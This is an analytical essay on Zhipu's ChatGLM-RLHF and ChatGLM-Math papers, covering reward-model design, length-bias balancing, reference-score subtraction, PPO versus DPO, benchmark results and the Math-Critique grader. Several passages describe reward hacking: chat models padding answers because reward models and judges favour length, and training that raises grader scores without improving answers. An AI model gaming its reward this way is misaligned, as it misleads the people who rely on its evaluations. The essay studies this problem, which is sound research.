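AlignBench gave Zhipu a way to measure what preference training added to ChatGLM. In April 2024, the company and its Tsinghua colleagues published such a measurement in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, which also describes the training system. The system follows the standard outline of human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. But the team was training models for a public chat service, and much of the paper covers problems the team ran into and the changes meant to fix them. Most of these changes make sense in theory, but the published experiments test only a few of them.

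### Prompts and comparisons

The team first filtered the prompts, the requests for the model to answer. It kept a prompt only if the user had a recognisable intention, the wording was clear and an answer was possible. "The weather, hmm" has no recognisable intention, "Make it shorter" with no text attached doesn't make clear what to shorten, and a request for next Saturday's lottery numbers can't be answered. When annotators compare two answers to a prompt like these, their choice depends on how they guess at its meaning, so the reward model learns little from it. But a good assistant responds to such prompts by asking what the user means or admitting that it doesn't know, and a reward model trained without them gets little practice in recognising either response.

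For the remaining prompts, annotators made 221,866 comparisons between answers, judging them on helpfulness and safety. At two minutes each, that is about 7,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Helpfulness and safety can conflict, for instance when one answer explains how to pick a lock and the other declines. A reward model that gives each answer a single number has to trade one against the other. The paper's results concern quality almost entirely and include no separate safety test, so they don't show how Zhipu's reward model balanced the two.

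### Two changes to the reward model

People often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes because it contains more and sometimes because it only looks more thorough. A reward model can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality, and a chat model trained against it will then pad its answers. The team tried to remove this signal from the data by grouping answer pairs according to their difference in length and balancing each group so that the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

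Suppose a bucket holds 700 pairs whose answers differ by 100 to 200 tokens, and annotators chose the longer answer in 500 of them. A reward model that always preferred the longer answer would be right 71 percent of the time. Discarding 300 of the 500 pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer would lower its accuracy to 50 percent. Balancing the whole dataset at once would not be enough. If annotators chose the longer answer in 300 of 800 pairs with a small difference in length and 500 of 800 pairs with a large one, they chose it in exactly half of the 1,600 pairs overall. But a model that preferred the longer answer when the difference was large would still be right in 62.5 percent of those pairs.

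Balancing discards data, 43 percent of the bucket in the first example. It may also discard useful information, because some long answers win by covering more of the question. And balanced training pairs don't guarantee that the reward model will ignore length in answers unlike those it has seen. The paper's ablation study (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what the part contributed) doesn't cover the balancing. The best evidence on it is indirect. The chat model's answers grew longer after training in three of four cases. Length bias has remained a problem since ChatGLM. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, still treats length as a prominent example of a false cue that reward models rely on.

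The other change concerned the size of the scores. Because the usual loss depends only on gaps, all the scores can drift up or down together, so the team added a penalty on their squares. With a weight $\lambda$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\big(r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2\big).$$

Scores of 10.6 and 10.0 have the same gap as scores of 0.3 and −0.3, so the first term is 0.44 for both pairs. But the squares add up to 212.4 for the first pair and only 0.18 for the second, so training pulls the scores towards zero. The penalty also shrinks the gap a little, since 0.2 and −0.2 have an even smaller sum of squares, and too large a weight would flatten the differences that the reward model is meant to measure. The idea is in general use, and SWIFT, a current training toolkit, has an optional penalty that centres reward scores on zero, though it is off by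 default.

Even with these changes, the reward models were not very accurate. On a test set whose human verdicts the team had carefully checked, the 32-billion-parameter model scored the preferred answer higher in 65 percent of pairs and the 6-billion model in 59 percent, where guessing would give 50. (Meta's largest Llama 2 reward model reached about 64 percent on a different test.) The two Zhipu models reached only 68 and 64 percent on their own training data, so memorisation was not the main problem. Either the annotators' choices were too inconsistent to predict, or they depended on qualities that the reward models couldn't detect. Inconsistency is a plausible explanation for the training data, since annotators in projects of this kind often agree with one another only 60 to 70 percent of the time, but less so for the carefully checked test set.

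A reward model that is wrong about a third of the time can still guide training if its errors don't consistently favour the same kinds of answer. Over a thousand comparisons, 650 correct judgements and 350 wrong ones leave a net 300 in favour of the better answers. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so if the reward model regularly gives high scores to confident but faulty proofs, training will produce more of them.

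### Subtracting a reference answer's score

The team also dropped prompts whose answers all scored about the same. A gap of 0.02 between two answers corresponds to a predicted preference of only 50.5 percent, so a model trained on such gaps would mostly learn the reward model's noise. But the filter shifts training towards prompts on which the reward model scores answers differently. If it can't distinguish a good proof from a bad one, prompts that ask for proofs are among the most likely to be dropped.

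Among the prompts that remained, scores ran higher for some kinds of task than for others, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't correct this. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding to every score an amount $\delta(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted human choices unchanged but can change how PPO trains the model.

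Zhipu's remedy was to generate one reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to each prompt before training and to reward the model for the difference:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Any $\delta(x)$ is present in both scores and cancels.

A small example shows why this helps. One prompt asks for a poem and another for a proof, and the model is equally likely to write either of two answers to each. The poems score 3.2 and 2.8, the proofs −1.8 and −2.2. The better answer leads by 0.4 in both cases, so training should favor it equally strongly on both prompts. A single parameter $\theta$, which starts at zero, sets the probability of the better answer to $\sigma(\theta)$. The basic policy gradient, on which PPO builds, multiplies the sampled answer's score by the slope of its log-probability, which is 0.5 for the better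 answer and −0.5 for the worse. The last column of the table assumes reference answers that score 3.0 for the poem and −2.0 for the proof.

| Answer drawn | Score | Update from the raw score | Update after subtracting the reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better poem | 3.2 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Worse poem | 2.8 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Better proof | −1.8 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Worse proof | −2.2 | +1.1 | +0.1 |

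With raw scores, the average update is correct, at 0.1 for both prompts, but single updates are off by 1.5 for the poem and 1.0 for the proof. Drawing the better proof makes that proof less likely. After 100 draws for the poem, the average would typically still be off by 0.15, which is more than the correct update itself. With the reference scores subtracted, every draw gives the correct update.

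The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. For any amount $b(x)$ that doesn't depend on the answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Raising the reward of every answer to a prompt can't make them all more likely, so the updates cancel on average, though not in any one batch. With PPO, this holds only approximately because of clipping. The reference answer doesn't have to be typical. If the reference poem had scored 3.4, the two updates would have been −0.1 and +0.3, which are noisier but have the same average. Hu and Wang describe a simpler practice of shifting all scores by one constant so that reference answers average zero. In the example, that constant would be 0.5, which leaves the poems near 2.5 and the proofs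 near −2.5.

PPO's value model also learns what score to expect and subtracts it. If its predictions were perfect, subtracting the reference answer's score would add nothing. But the value model has to learn the typical score for each kind of prompt during training, and until it does, its errors affect the updates. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO treats two reward functions that differ only by a $\delta(x)$ differently if the value model starts from the same point for both. With the reference score subtracted, rewards start near zero on every kind of prompt, because the model's answers and the reference answers initially come from nearly the same distribution. The Zhipu team found training stable enough to omit the usual rescaling of rewards and advantages. The team acknowledges a similar idea from Wu and colleagues, who went further and compared two newly generated answers to each prompt,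 which removed the need for a value model.

The score of one reference answer is only a rough estimate of a prompt's average score. Suppose scores have variance $u$ between prompts and variance $v$ among answers to the same prompt. The raw rewards then have a variance of $u + v$. Subtracting the average score of $k$ reference answers leaves a variance of $v(1 + 1/k)$, which is $2v$ for one answer and $1.2v$ for five. A single reference answer therefore reduces the variance only if scores vary more between prompts than among answers to the same prompt.

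Experiments elsewhere loosely fit this arithmetic. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tried the same subtraction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and varied the number of reference answers. On helpfulness prompts, their model's wins against a model trained with ordinary PPO exceeded its losses by 2.9 points with one reference answer, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness prompts, the margins were 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7, with no clear trend. GPT-4 and human annotators judged only about 100 prompts of each kind, so chance could move any of these margins by 8 points or so. Still, Zhipu may have missed part of the benefit by using only one reference answer. Shen and colleagues also found that the method helped most on prompts where the SFT model had scored badly.

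Zhipu tested the reference score by running PPO twice on the 32-billion-parameter model, once with the score and once without, with otherwise identical settings. Reward rose in much the same way in both runs. It started near zero in the run with the reference score, and the team credits this with stabilising training. As printed, the paper's results show that the KL divergence from the SFT model, which measures drift, rose much less in the run without the reference score, and the team describes this as expected. That would be a strange thing to expect of a method introduced to steady training, so the two labels are probably swapped. If they aren't, the reference score brought no extra reward and made the model drift further. The team did not compare the quality of the answers from the two runs, so Zhipu's case for the reference score is about stability alone.

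### A forgotten name and broken JSON

After reinforcement learning, the model did worse at some things it had learned in SFT. The SFT model gave its name as ChatGLM when users asked who it was, but the later model called itself "an AI assistant". It also produced invalid JSON, a structured data format that one missing bracket can make unreadable to other software. The team calls this capability forgetting and suggests that it happens because the SFT and reinforcement-learning data cover different things and because the reward model doesn't capture such details.

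The KL penalty is meant to prevent forgetting, but it applies only to prompts in the reinforcement-learning set. If none of those prompts are about the model's name, its answer to that question can change without penalty. Training on essays can cause this by accident, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. The penalty also measures how far the probabilities have moved, not how much the change matters, so leaving a bracket out of a JSON file may be penalized no more than leaving an adverb out of a letter.

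The team's answer was to keep a little supervised fine-tuning going throughout. Each training step combined the reward on the model's own answers with an imitation loss on a small set $D_S$ of human-written examples for particular tasks:

$$L = -\sum_{x} R(x,y) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{(x,y) \in D_S} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much imitation counts relative to reward. OpenAI had used a similar method in InstructGPT, with ordinary pre-training text in place of the examples. Zhipu's version is more targeted, since an example of correct JSON directly teaches the model a skill that a general penalty on drift would preserve only by luck. But it protects only the abilities that someone thought to include in the set, and a company often learns which abilities need protection when a customer finds them broken. The team published no counts of naming or JSON errors with and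 without the extra loss, so readers cannot check its effect.

### DPO and the trouble with PPO

Although DPO needs no reward model, Zhipu trained one and used it to pick the pairs, matching answers that scored well with answers that scored badly. The team could then make pairs for many more prompts without going back to the annotators. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares training with a learned reward to semi-supervised learning, in which a model trained on a limited set of labelled examples supplies labels for many more. The risk is that the chat model also learns the reward model's mistakes. A wide gap between two scores makes it less likely that the pair is ranked wrongly, but doesn't rule it out.

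Wu and colleagues had also combined DPO with a reward model, in a version that generates new pairs during training. Against their own algorithm, the resulting model won 49.5 percent of comparisons judged by the reward model and 45.4 percent of those judged by GPT-4. It had also drifted further from the SFT model. The gap between the two win rates is modest, but it would be expected if training had partly raised the reward model's scores without making the responses better for readers.

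DPO's practical advantage at Zhipu was that it fitted the existing training setup. Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes more memory than a single graphics chip has, so engineers divide the work among several chips in three main ways. With data parallelism, groups of chips work on different examples. With tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication. With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. Zhipu used all three for pre-training and SFT. It could also use them for DPO because the answers already exist when training begins, and a chip can start on another batch as soon as it has passed one on.

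Pipeline parallelism works poorly for generating text because the model can't start on the next token until the current one has gone through the last layer. If four chips share the layers and only one batch is under way, each chip works a quarter of the time and waits for the rest. An answer of 380 tokens needs 380 passes through the layers, one after another. PPO generates fresh answers in every round, and this usually takes more than 80 percent of its training time. Idle chips during generation therefore slow training a lot, whereas making the gradient updates twice as fast would shorten a run by a tenth at most. So the team dropped pipeline parallelism for PPO and used only data and tensor parallelism. It also looked at public PPO software that spreads the model's parameters over many chips and gathers them when needed, but found that the chips spent too much time communicating. The PPO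 runs lasted 600 to 800 iterations.

PPO trains the model on its own latest answers, so the team expected it to do better than DPO or rejection sampling. The team reported experiments comparing PPO with DPO, but none with rejection sampling.

### Scores and answer lengths

The team scored the 6-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on AlignBench before and after preference training, with gpt-4-0613 as the judge. The models always chose the most likely next token, which makes the scores repeatable but tends to lower them slightly. The last row gives the average answer length.

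| | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B PPO | 6B SFT | 6B DPO | 6B PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 | 4.80 | 5.64 | 5.93 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 | 5.17 | 4.60 | 5.08 |
| Fundamental language | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 | 5.21 | 4.94 | 5.28 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 | 6.72 | 6.85 | 7.13 |
| Open-ended questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 | 6.55 | 7.29 | 6.84 |
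| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 | 6.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 | 2.71 | 3.41 | 3.57 |
| Logical reasoning | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| Tokens per answer | 305.6 | 410.9 | 379.6 | 255.3 | 427.5 | 237.4 |

PPO raised the overall score of the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, by 0.38, and DPO raised it by 0.31. If each overall score has a standard error of about 0.1, the gain from PPO is too large to be explained by chance, but its 0.07-point lead over DPO could be. PPO also led by 0.10 in the smaller model, which gives some support to the team's claim of a "slight edge". However, DPO did better in the larger model on writing, open-ended questions, role play and mathematics. The same table shows a similar gain outside Zhipu, with DPO raising the score of a 67-billion-parameter chat model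 from the Chinese company DeepSeek from 6.43 to 6.69.

The team concludes that its reward model suits creative work but is of limited use for mathematics and logic, because people's preferences lean towards style and formatting. The larger model did gain most from PPO in open-ended questions (1.05 points), but its next biggest gain was in logic (0.60), slightly ahead of role play (0.58) and writing (0.47). The smaller model gained most in professional knowledge (1.13) and mathematics (0.86), and got worse at role play. With between 38 and 124 questions in each category, many of these differences are probably noise. The table shows that preference training helped overall, but it gives little evidence of where it helped.

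Given the bias of model judges towards long answers, length is the obvious rival explanation for the gains. The team raises this itself and grants that longer answers may account for part of the improvement in creative writing. It then writes that all the trained models gave longer answers than the SFT model, which its own figures contradict. The 6-billion PPO model's answers were 7 percent shorter than before. (The percentages printed for the larger model, 32.6 for DPO and 22.9 for PPO, are also slightly off; the token counts give 34.5 and 24.2.)

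The slip hides the paper's best evidence on whether longer answers explain the higher scores. The 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO gained 0.32 points on AlignBench while writing slightly less, so length can't explain its gain. DPO made the same model's answers 67 percent longer but raised its score by only 0.22. Length could well explain the 32-billion-parameter model's gains, because both methods made its answers at least 24 percent longer and its scores rose with the length. Comparing answers of similar length from before and after training would have done much to settle the question.

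### What people preferred

In the human evaluation, annotators rather than GPT-4 compared the 32-billion-parameter PPO model's answers with the SFT model's on 400 Chinese prompts, 50 in each of eight subjects. Two people assessed each pair, and the rules allowed ties freely so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

| Subject | PPO wins | Ties | SFT wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% | 32 |
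| Role play | 42% | 42% | 16% | 26 |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% | 22 |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% | 16 |
| Semantic extraction | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% | 8 |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% | 4 |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% | 2 |
| Overall | 30% | 55% | 15% | 15 |

The "15% more wins" in the abstract comes from the last row and is a difference of 15 percentage points. The PPO model won twice as often as the SFT model, or two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. For users, the effect is smaller than it sounds either way, because annotators saw no clear difference in 55 percent of cases.

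The overall difference of 15 points is solid, with a standard error of a little over 3 points. This assumes that the two assessments led to one verdict for each of the 50 prompts in a subject, which would explain why every percentage for a single subject is an even number. The results by subject are much less certain, with standard errors of 7 to 11 points, and only the first four differences in the table are clearly larger than chance would explain. The team doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed, and it didn't have people evaluate DPO. The evaluation also doesn't rule out an effect of length, because people like long answers too.

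Human annotators and GPT-4 disagreed on where the PPO model had improved. Annotators preferred it on knowledge by 22 points, but GPT-4's score for its professional knowledge on AlignBench fell by 0.20. In logic, GPT-4's score rose by 0.60, while annotators saw almost no change. The two tests used different prompts, and the knowledge questions on Zhipu's internal test may have been easier than AlignBench's professional ones.

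The gain in programming surprised the team, because in its experience the reward model had trouble spotting errors in code. Much of the gain reflects the prompts, which were mostly requests for practical guidance, such as how to set up Anaconda, a collection of Python tools, on Linux. A clear explanation helps a lot with such requests, whereas on HumanEval the model has to write a function that passes tests.

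The human evaluation and the larger model's AlignBench score agree on mathematics, where PPO made little difference. Annotators gave PPO a lead of 2 points, and the score moved from 5.87 to 5.85. Preference training can help more than this. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* includes a statement by Meta that learning from preference rankings through PPO and DPO greatly improved Llama 3's reasoning and coding. Zhipu used the same two algorithms, so its comparisons and reward model more likely explain the difference. Solutions to hard problems are difficult to compare, because an annotator can see at once which is tidier but has to work through both to find out which is right.

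## ChatGLM-Math, a model trained on its own critic's verdicts (April 2024)

*ChatGLM-Math* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), released in the same month as *ChatGLM-RLHF*, used a language model called Math-Critique to do the annotators' work. Math-Critique grades worked solutions using an answer key, which makes it much easier to tell which of two solutions is right. The team trained ChatGLM on the solutions that passed. They called the method Self-Critique because the critic and the chat model both start from the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

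The team wanted to improve mathematics without harming conversation, and cited two models that had gained in one and lost in the other. DPO raised the AlignBench language score of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model from 7.11 to 7.60, but lowered its average on GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) from 58.3 to 57.7. The mathematics version of InternLM2, an open Chinese model with 20 billion parameters, averages 60.2 on the two tests, against 57.2 for the ordinary chat version, but its language score is 15 percent lower, at 6.53 instead of 7.68. DeepSeek's loss is small and is consistent with *ChatGLM-RLHF*, where PPO left the larger model's mathematics roughly unchanged. InternLM2's loss would be serious for a company whose only public chatbot has to handle both writing and mathematics.

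### The critic

Math-Critique reads a question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded. It writes a short analysis and then gives a score from 1 to 10. Its instructions give the final result priority over the working.

| Score | Final result | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | wrong | goes wrong at the start |
| 3–5 | wrong | right in the first half, wrong later |
| 6–8 | right | some steps wrong |
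| 9–10 | right | all steps right |

The reward model in *ChatGLM-RLHF* scored solutions without access to the correct answer. Math-Critique is given the reference answer, and can also recognise a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form. In one published example, the solution to a set of linear equations contains a free constant, written as $k$ in the reference and $p$ in ChatGLM's answer. A program that compares the two strings would reject the answer, but Math-Critique gave it a score of 9.

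To train the critic, the team collected questions from junior high school to university level, mostly from exams, along with answers from several versions of ChatGLM and other models. Two existing graders scored the answers: CritiqueLLM, Zhipu's substitute for GPT-4 as a judge, and an outcome reward model, which estimates whether a solution reaches the right result. The team used scores at the top or bottom of the scale as labels without further checks, which gave 10,000 training examples. People sorted another 5,000 answers, whose scores fell in the uncertain middle range, into the four bands, and did the same for 800 test answers.

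On the test, Math-Critique correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.2 percent for GPT-4-0613 and 62.1 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its lead over GPT-4 was two or three answers in 800. Math-Critique and GPT-4 also placed answers in the four bands about equally well, with correlations with human graders of 0.804 and 0.805. Math-Critique had some advantage because the team took the test answers from the same collection as the model's training data, but it had only 32 billion parameters, Zhipu could run it itself, and it graded these answers about as well as GPT-4 did.

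Whether 90 percent is good enough depends on how often the chat model solves the problem. Suppose the critic misjudges one in ten right answers and one in ten wrong ones. If the chat model solves a problem half the time, 100 attempts yield 45 right solutions that pass and 5 wrong ones. If it solves the problem one time in ten, 9 right solutions and 9 wrong ones pass, so half of the new training examples for that problem are wrong. The real critic may be stricter or more lenient, but Xu and colleagues don't give separate error rates for right and wrong answers.

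The written analyses are less reliable than the scores. In another published example, the task is to find $y$ in $4x - 3y = 12$ when $x$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, answered −4, −2, 0 and 2, of which only the first is right. Math-Critique gave it a 3, which is reasonable. Its analysis corrected the values for $x = 1$ and $x = 3$ but missed the error at $x = 2$, where $y$ should be −4/3. The team still presents this as a case where the critic located the mistake accurately.

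### From sampled answers to training data

The first stage of training is rejection sampling, which the team calls rejective fine-tuning, or RFT. It grouped similar questions and drew evenly from the groups, so that no type of problem would dominate. The chat model then answered each question five to ten times, and Math-Critique graded the answers. With $C$ for the critic's score and $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{in}$ for the answers to question $q_i$, the training set is

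$$D_{\text{RFT}} = \Big\{(q_i, a_{ij}) \;\Big|\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} C(a_{ix}) < 1 \;\text{ and }\; C(a_{ij}) > 0.7\Big\}.$$

The bounds make sense only if $C$ runs from 0 to 1, although the critic's scores run from 1 to 10. The condition on the average is meant to remove questions that the model always gets right, and the other condition keeps only good answers.

One problem in the paper is to find a two-digit number whose tens digit is 2 more than its units digit and whose digits multiply to 34 less than the number. The solutions are 42 and 97. Suppose the model answers six times and the critic gives these (invented) scores.

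| Sampled answer | Score | Used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 42 and 97, every step right | 10 | yes |
| 42 and 97, every step right but terse | 9 | yes |
| 42 and 97, one faulty line | 7 | no |
| 42 only, the other solution lost near the end | 5 | no |
| 64, after a slip in solving the equation | 4 | no |
| wrong, "34 less than" misread as an inequality | 1 | no |

Divided by ten, the scores average 0.6, so the question stays in, and the top two answers exceed 0.7. (GPT-4-0613 did answer 64 to this problem, and ChatGLM after SFT did misread the condition as an inequality.) The rule is flawed because it would also keep the question if all six answers had scored 9, for an average of 0.9, although the model would have nothing left to learn from it. The formula works as the team describes if $C$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but the next stage needs finer scores.

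The team mixed the accepted solutions with the ordinary SFT data and fine-tuned the base model for 8,000 steps, with 64 examples per step. The resulting model then answered questions again to provide data for DPO. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, the team paired the two answers whose scores were furthest apart. If the new scores for the two-digit problem were 10, 9, 9, 9, 5 and 2, the pair would be the 10 and the 2. If all six answers were right, the team would leave the problem out. As in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, a wide gap makes wrongly ranked pairs less likely. However, the model is then trained to distinguish perfect solutions from very poor ones, and the near miss that scored 5 goes unused, though it may be closer to the model's usual mistakes.

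Both answers in a pair come from the newly fine-tuned model, which the team found critically important. DPO ran for 500 steps of 64 pairs, and it was unstable without help. The team therefore added an imitation loss on the right solution, much as *ChatGLM-RLHF* had used one against forgetting:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{CE}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. In the formula, $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the DPO loss, but in the text below it, $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the imitation loss. The team tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At 0.5, the imitation loss has twice the weight of the DPO loss according to the formula, but half its weight according to the text. The two agree only at 1, and Xu and colleagues don't report which value they chose.

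They also tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for DPO's own coefficient $\beta$, all higher than usual. With $\beta = 1$, an implied reward gap of 0.6 requires the right answer to become only 35 percent more likely and the wrong one 26 percent less likely, far smaller changes than with $\beta = 0.1$. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to move far from where it started, which should help it keep its other abilities.

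### Results

A program can check the answers in the first four tests below, and model judges graded the last three. Ape210k and CMath contain Chinese school problems. The Hungarian exam is Hungary's 2023 final school exam in mathematics, which human annotators graded out of 117 points.

| | SFT | After rejection sampling | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| MATH | 29.0 | 39.5 | 40.6 |
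| Ape210k | 78.0 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| CMath | 79.8 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Hungarian exam | 39 | 58 | 73 |
| MathUserEval (1–10) | 3.25 | 4.01 | 4.23 |
| AlignBench, language | 7.37 | 7.42 | 7.80 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.03 | 8.08 |

The improvement in mathematics is large and appears on every test. On MATH, the trained model overtook DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model (32.6) and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen (31.8), but not GPT-4-0613 (45.8). Rejection sampling contributed 10.5 of the 11.6 points gained on MATH and nearly all of the gain on GSM8K. These two tests favour the method somewhat, because the team used the questions in the tests' training sets to build its own training data.

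The Hungarian exam has no training set, which makes it a better test of whether the skill carries over to new problems. DPO raised the score by 15 points, more than on any test that a program can check. The exam has 33 questions worth 3.5 points on average, so the gain equals about four questions and may be partly due to chance. The final score of 73 is 62 percent of the available points, slightly below the 75 scored by Zhipu's larger model, GLM-4.

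MathUserEval is the team's own test of 545 open-ended questions, which come from university exams and from annotators who asked ChatGLM the kind of mathematics question they met in daily life. Of these, 342 are elementary (calculation, algebra, geometry and trigonometry) and 203 are advanced (calculus, linear algebra, probability and discrete mathematics). GPT-4-1106-preview graded the answers with AlignBench's method. The team reports that the trained model surpassed GPT-4-0613 by 4.23 to 4.14, but if scores on single questions vary by about 3 points, chance could easily produce such a lead. The gaps within each category are larger. ChatGLM led on elementary questions by 4.01 to 3.34, and GPT-4-0613 led on advanced ones by 5.33 to 4.59. The starting score is also uncertain, because the SFT model has 3.25 in the main results and 3.39 in the appendix, which put the gain from training at 30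 percent and 25 percent respectively.

Questions of medium difficulty improved most, as expected given the filters. The team measured a question's difficulty by the average score of 24 models on it. Rejection sampling helped most where that average was between 4 and 6, and DPO where it was between 5 and 7.

The trained model still made arithmetic errors. In a question about two factories, it multiplied 424 by 1.06 and got 448.24 instead of 449.44, then subtracted 424 from 525 and got 21 instead of 101. It still correctly concluded that the gap between the factories was growing. On MATH problems with a diagram, its accuracy was 23 percent, compared with 40 percent overall.

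### Which part of the training helped

The team retrained the model with parts of the training data left out. "Academic" questions come from public datasets, and "real scenarios" questions are closer to what users ask. In this comparison, Math-Critique itself graded MathUserEval, and the Ape210k and MATH scores come from samples of 500 questions.

| Mathematics data | MathUserEval | Ape210k | GSM8K | MATH |
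|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling: none | 3.29 | 85.9 | 74.8 | 27.6 |
| Rejection sampling: academic only | 3.29 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 36.0 |
| Rejection sampling: real scenarios only | 3.72 | 75.8 | 81.0 | 36.2 |
| Rejection sampling: both | 3.74 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 |
| DPO: general pairs only | 4.14 | 87.8 | 81.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO: general and mathematics pairs | 4.37 | 89.4 | 82.6 | 41.0 |

Almost all of the gain on MathUserEval came from training on questions from real scenarios, which also raised scores on GSM8K and MATH. Academic questions did not improve the MathUserEval score. These results support Zhipu's belief that real users' requests make better training data than standard exercises. The Ape210k score of 85.9 for the model trained without any new mathematics data looks wrong, because it is ten points higher than with either source alone and eight points higher than the SFT model's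 score in the main results.

The last two rows show that the DPO stage also used general preference pairs unrelated to Math-Critique. These pairs are the most likely reason that conversation improved. The AlignBench language score rose by only 0.05 during rejection sampling, but by 0.38 during DPO. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, ordinary DPO had raised the average of the same six categories by 0.41 in a slightly older model of the same size. So the experiments show that Zhipu could add mathematics training without damaging ChatGLM's language, which InternLM2's developers had not managed, but not that learning mathematics from a critic improves language.

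The general pairs alone also raised the MathUserEval score, as graded by Math-Critique, from 3.74 to 4.14, while GSM8K and MATH scores fell slightly. Clearer explanations may have improved the answers to open-ended questions, but Math-Critique may also give higher grades for presentation, as other model judges do. The gap between MathUserEval's two graders is consistent with the second explanation. From rejection sampling to the end of DPO, the score rose by 0.63 with Math-Critique, which had helped select the training pairs, but by only 0.22 with GPT-4.

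The team didn't train a model on solutions chosen by a simple program, which is the most important comparison for judging the method. Every question had a reference answer, so such a program could have picked out many of the right solutions by comparing results. The gains could therefore come largely from fine-tuning on right solutions, however they were chosen. Later research suggests that a critic would have made a difference on questions with complex answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), models learned about equally well from a rule-based checker and a model-based one when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but the choice of checker mattered a great deal when the answers were more complex mathematical objects.

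### How much supervision came from outside

Xu and colleagues report that people sorted 5,000 of the critic's 15,000 training examples by hand. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that the method improves a model through feedback it generates itself, "thereby eliminating the need for external supervisory models and manual annotations". The team calls the sorting a one-time effort, which is fair, but the critic's ability to grade doubtful cases probably depends on it.

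The other 10,000 labels came partly from CritiqueLLM, which was trained on critiques written by GPT-4. According to Ke and colleagues, GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers for those critiques, which people then checked and corrected. Math-Critique therefore learned some of GPT-4's judgement indirectly, which makes their equal accuracy less surprising.

Reference answers are a third kind of outside help, and the only one the method needs permanently. Exam boards and the makers of GSM8K and MATH wrote them. Without these answers, Math-Critique would have to solve each problem before grading a response. In their fuller account, Xu and colleagues accurately call the method "weakly supervised". Once the critic exists, Zhipu can run new rounds on any question with a known answer without hiring annotators or paying OpenAI. The team had a practical reason to avoid manual annotation, which takes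 weeks. By the time it is finished, the base model may have had more pre-training and make different mistakes.

### Later evidence on trained critics

Researchers have since tested how much a grader depends on a reference, mostly with proofs, which may have no final number to compare. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), OpenAI's o3 graded proofs with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, it gave a higher score in over 60 percent of cases and overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a scale of 0 to 7. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues found a smaller effect in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), where they asked models only whether a proof was right. A reference solution raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 70.7 to 75.4 percent, but GPT-5 scored 89 percent with or without one. Strong models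 can apparently find the errors on their own. Math-Critique is much older and weaker than GPT-5, so it probably relied heavily on its references.

Later work supports the decision to train a critic on human verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues used reinforcement learning on human labels to raise the same small judge from 70.7 to 83.8 percent, or 88.1 percent with a vote over five runs. Two human experts agreed in 90.4 percent of cases. Training isn't always necessary, though. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), specialised prompts raised the accuracy of smaller open models by up to 9.1 percent. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-35B, which is about the size of Math-Critique, matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

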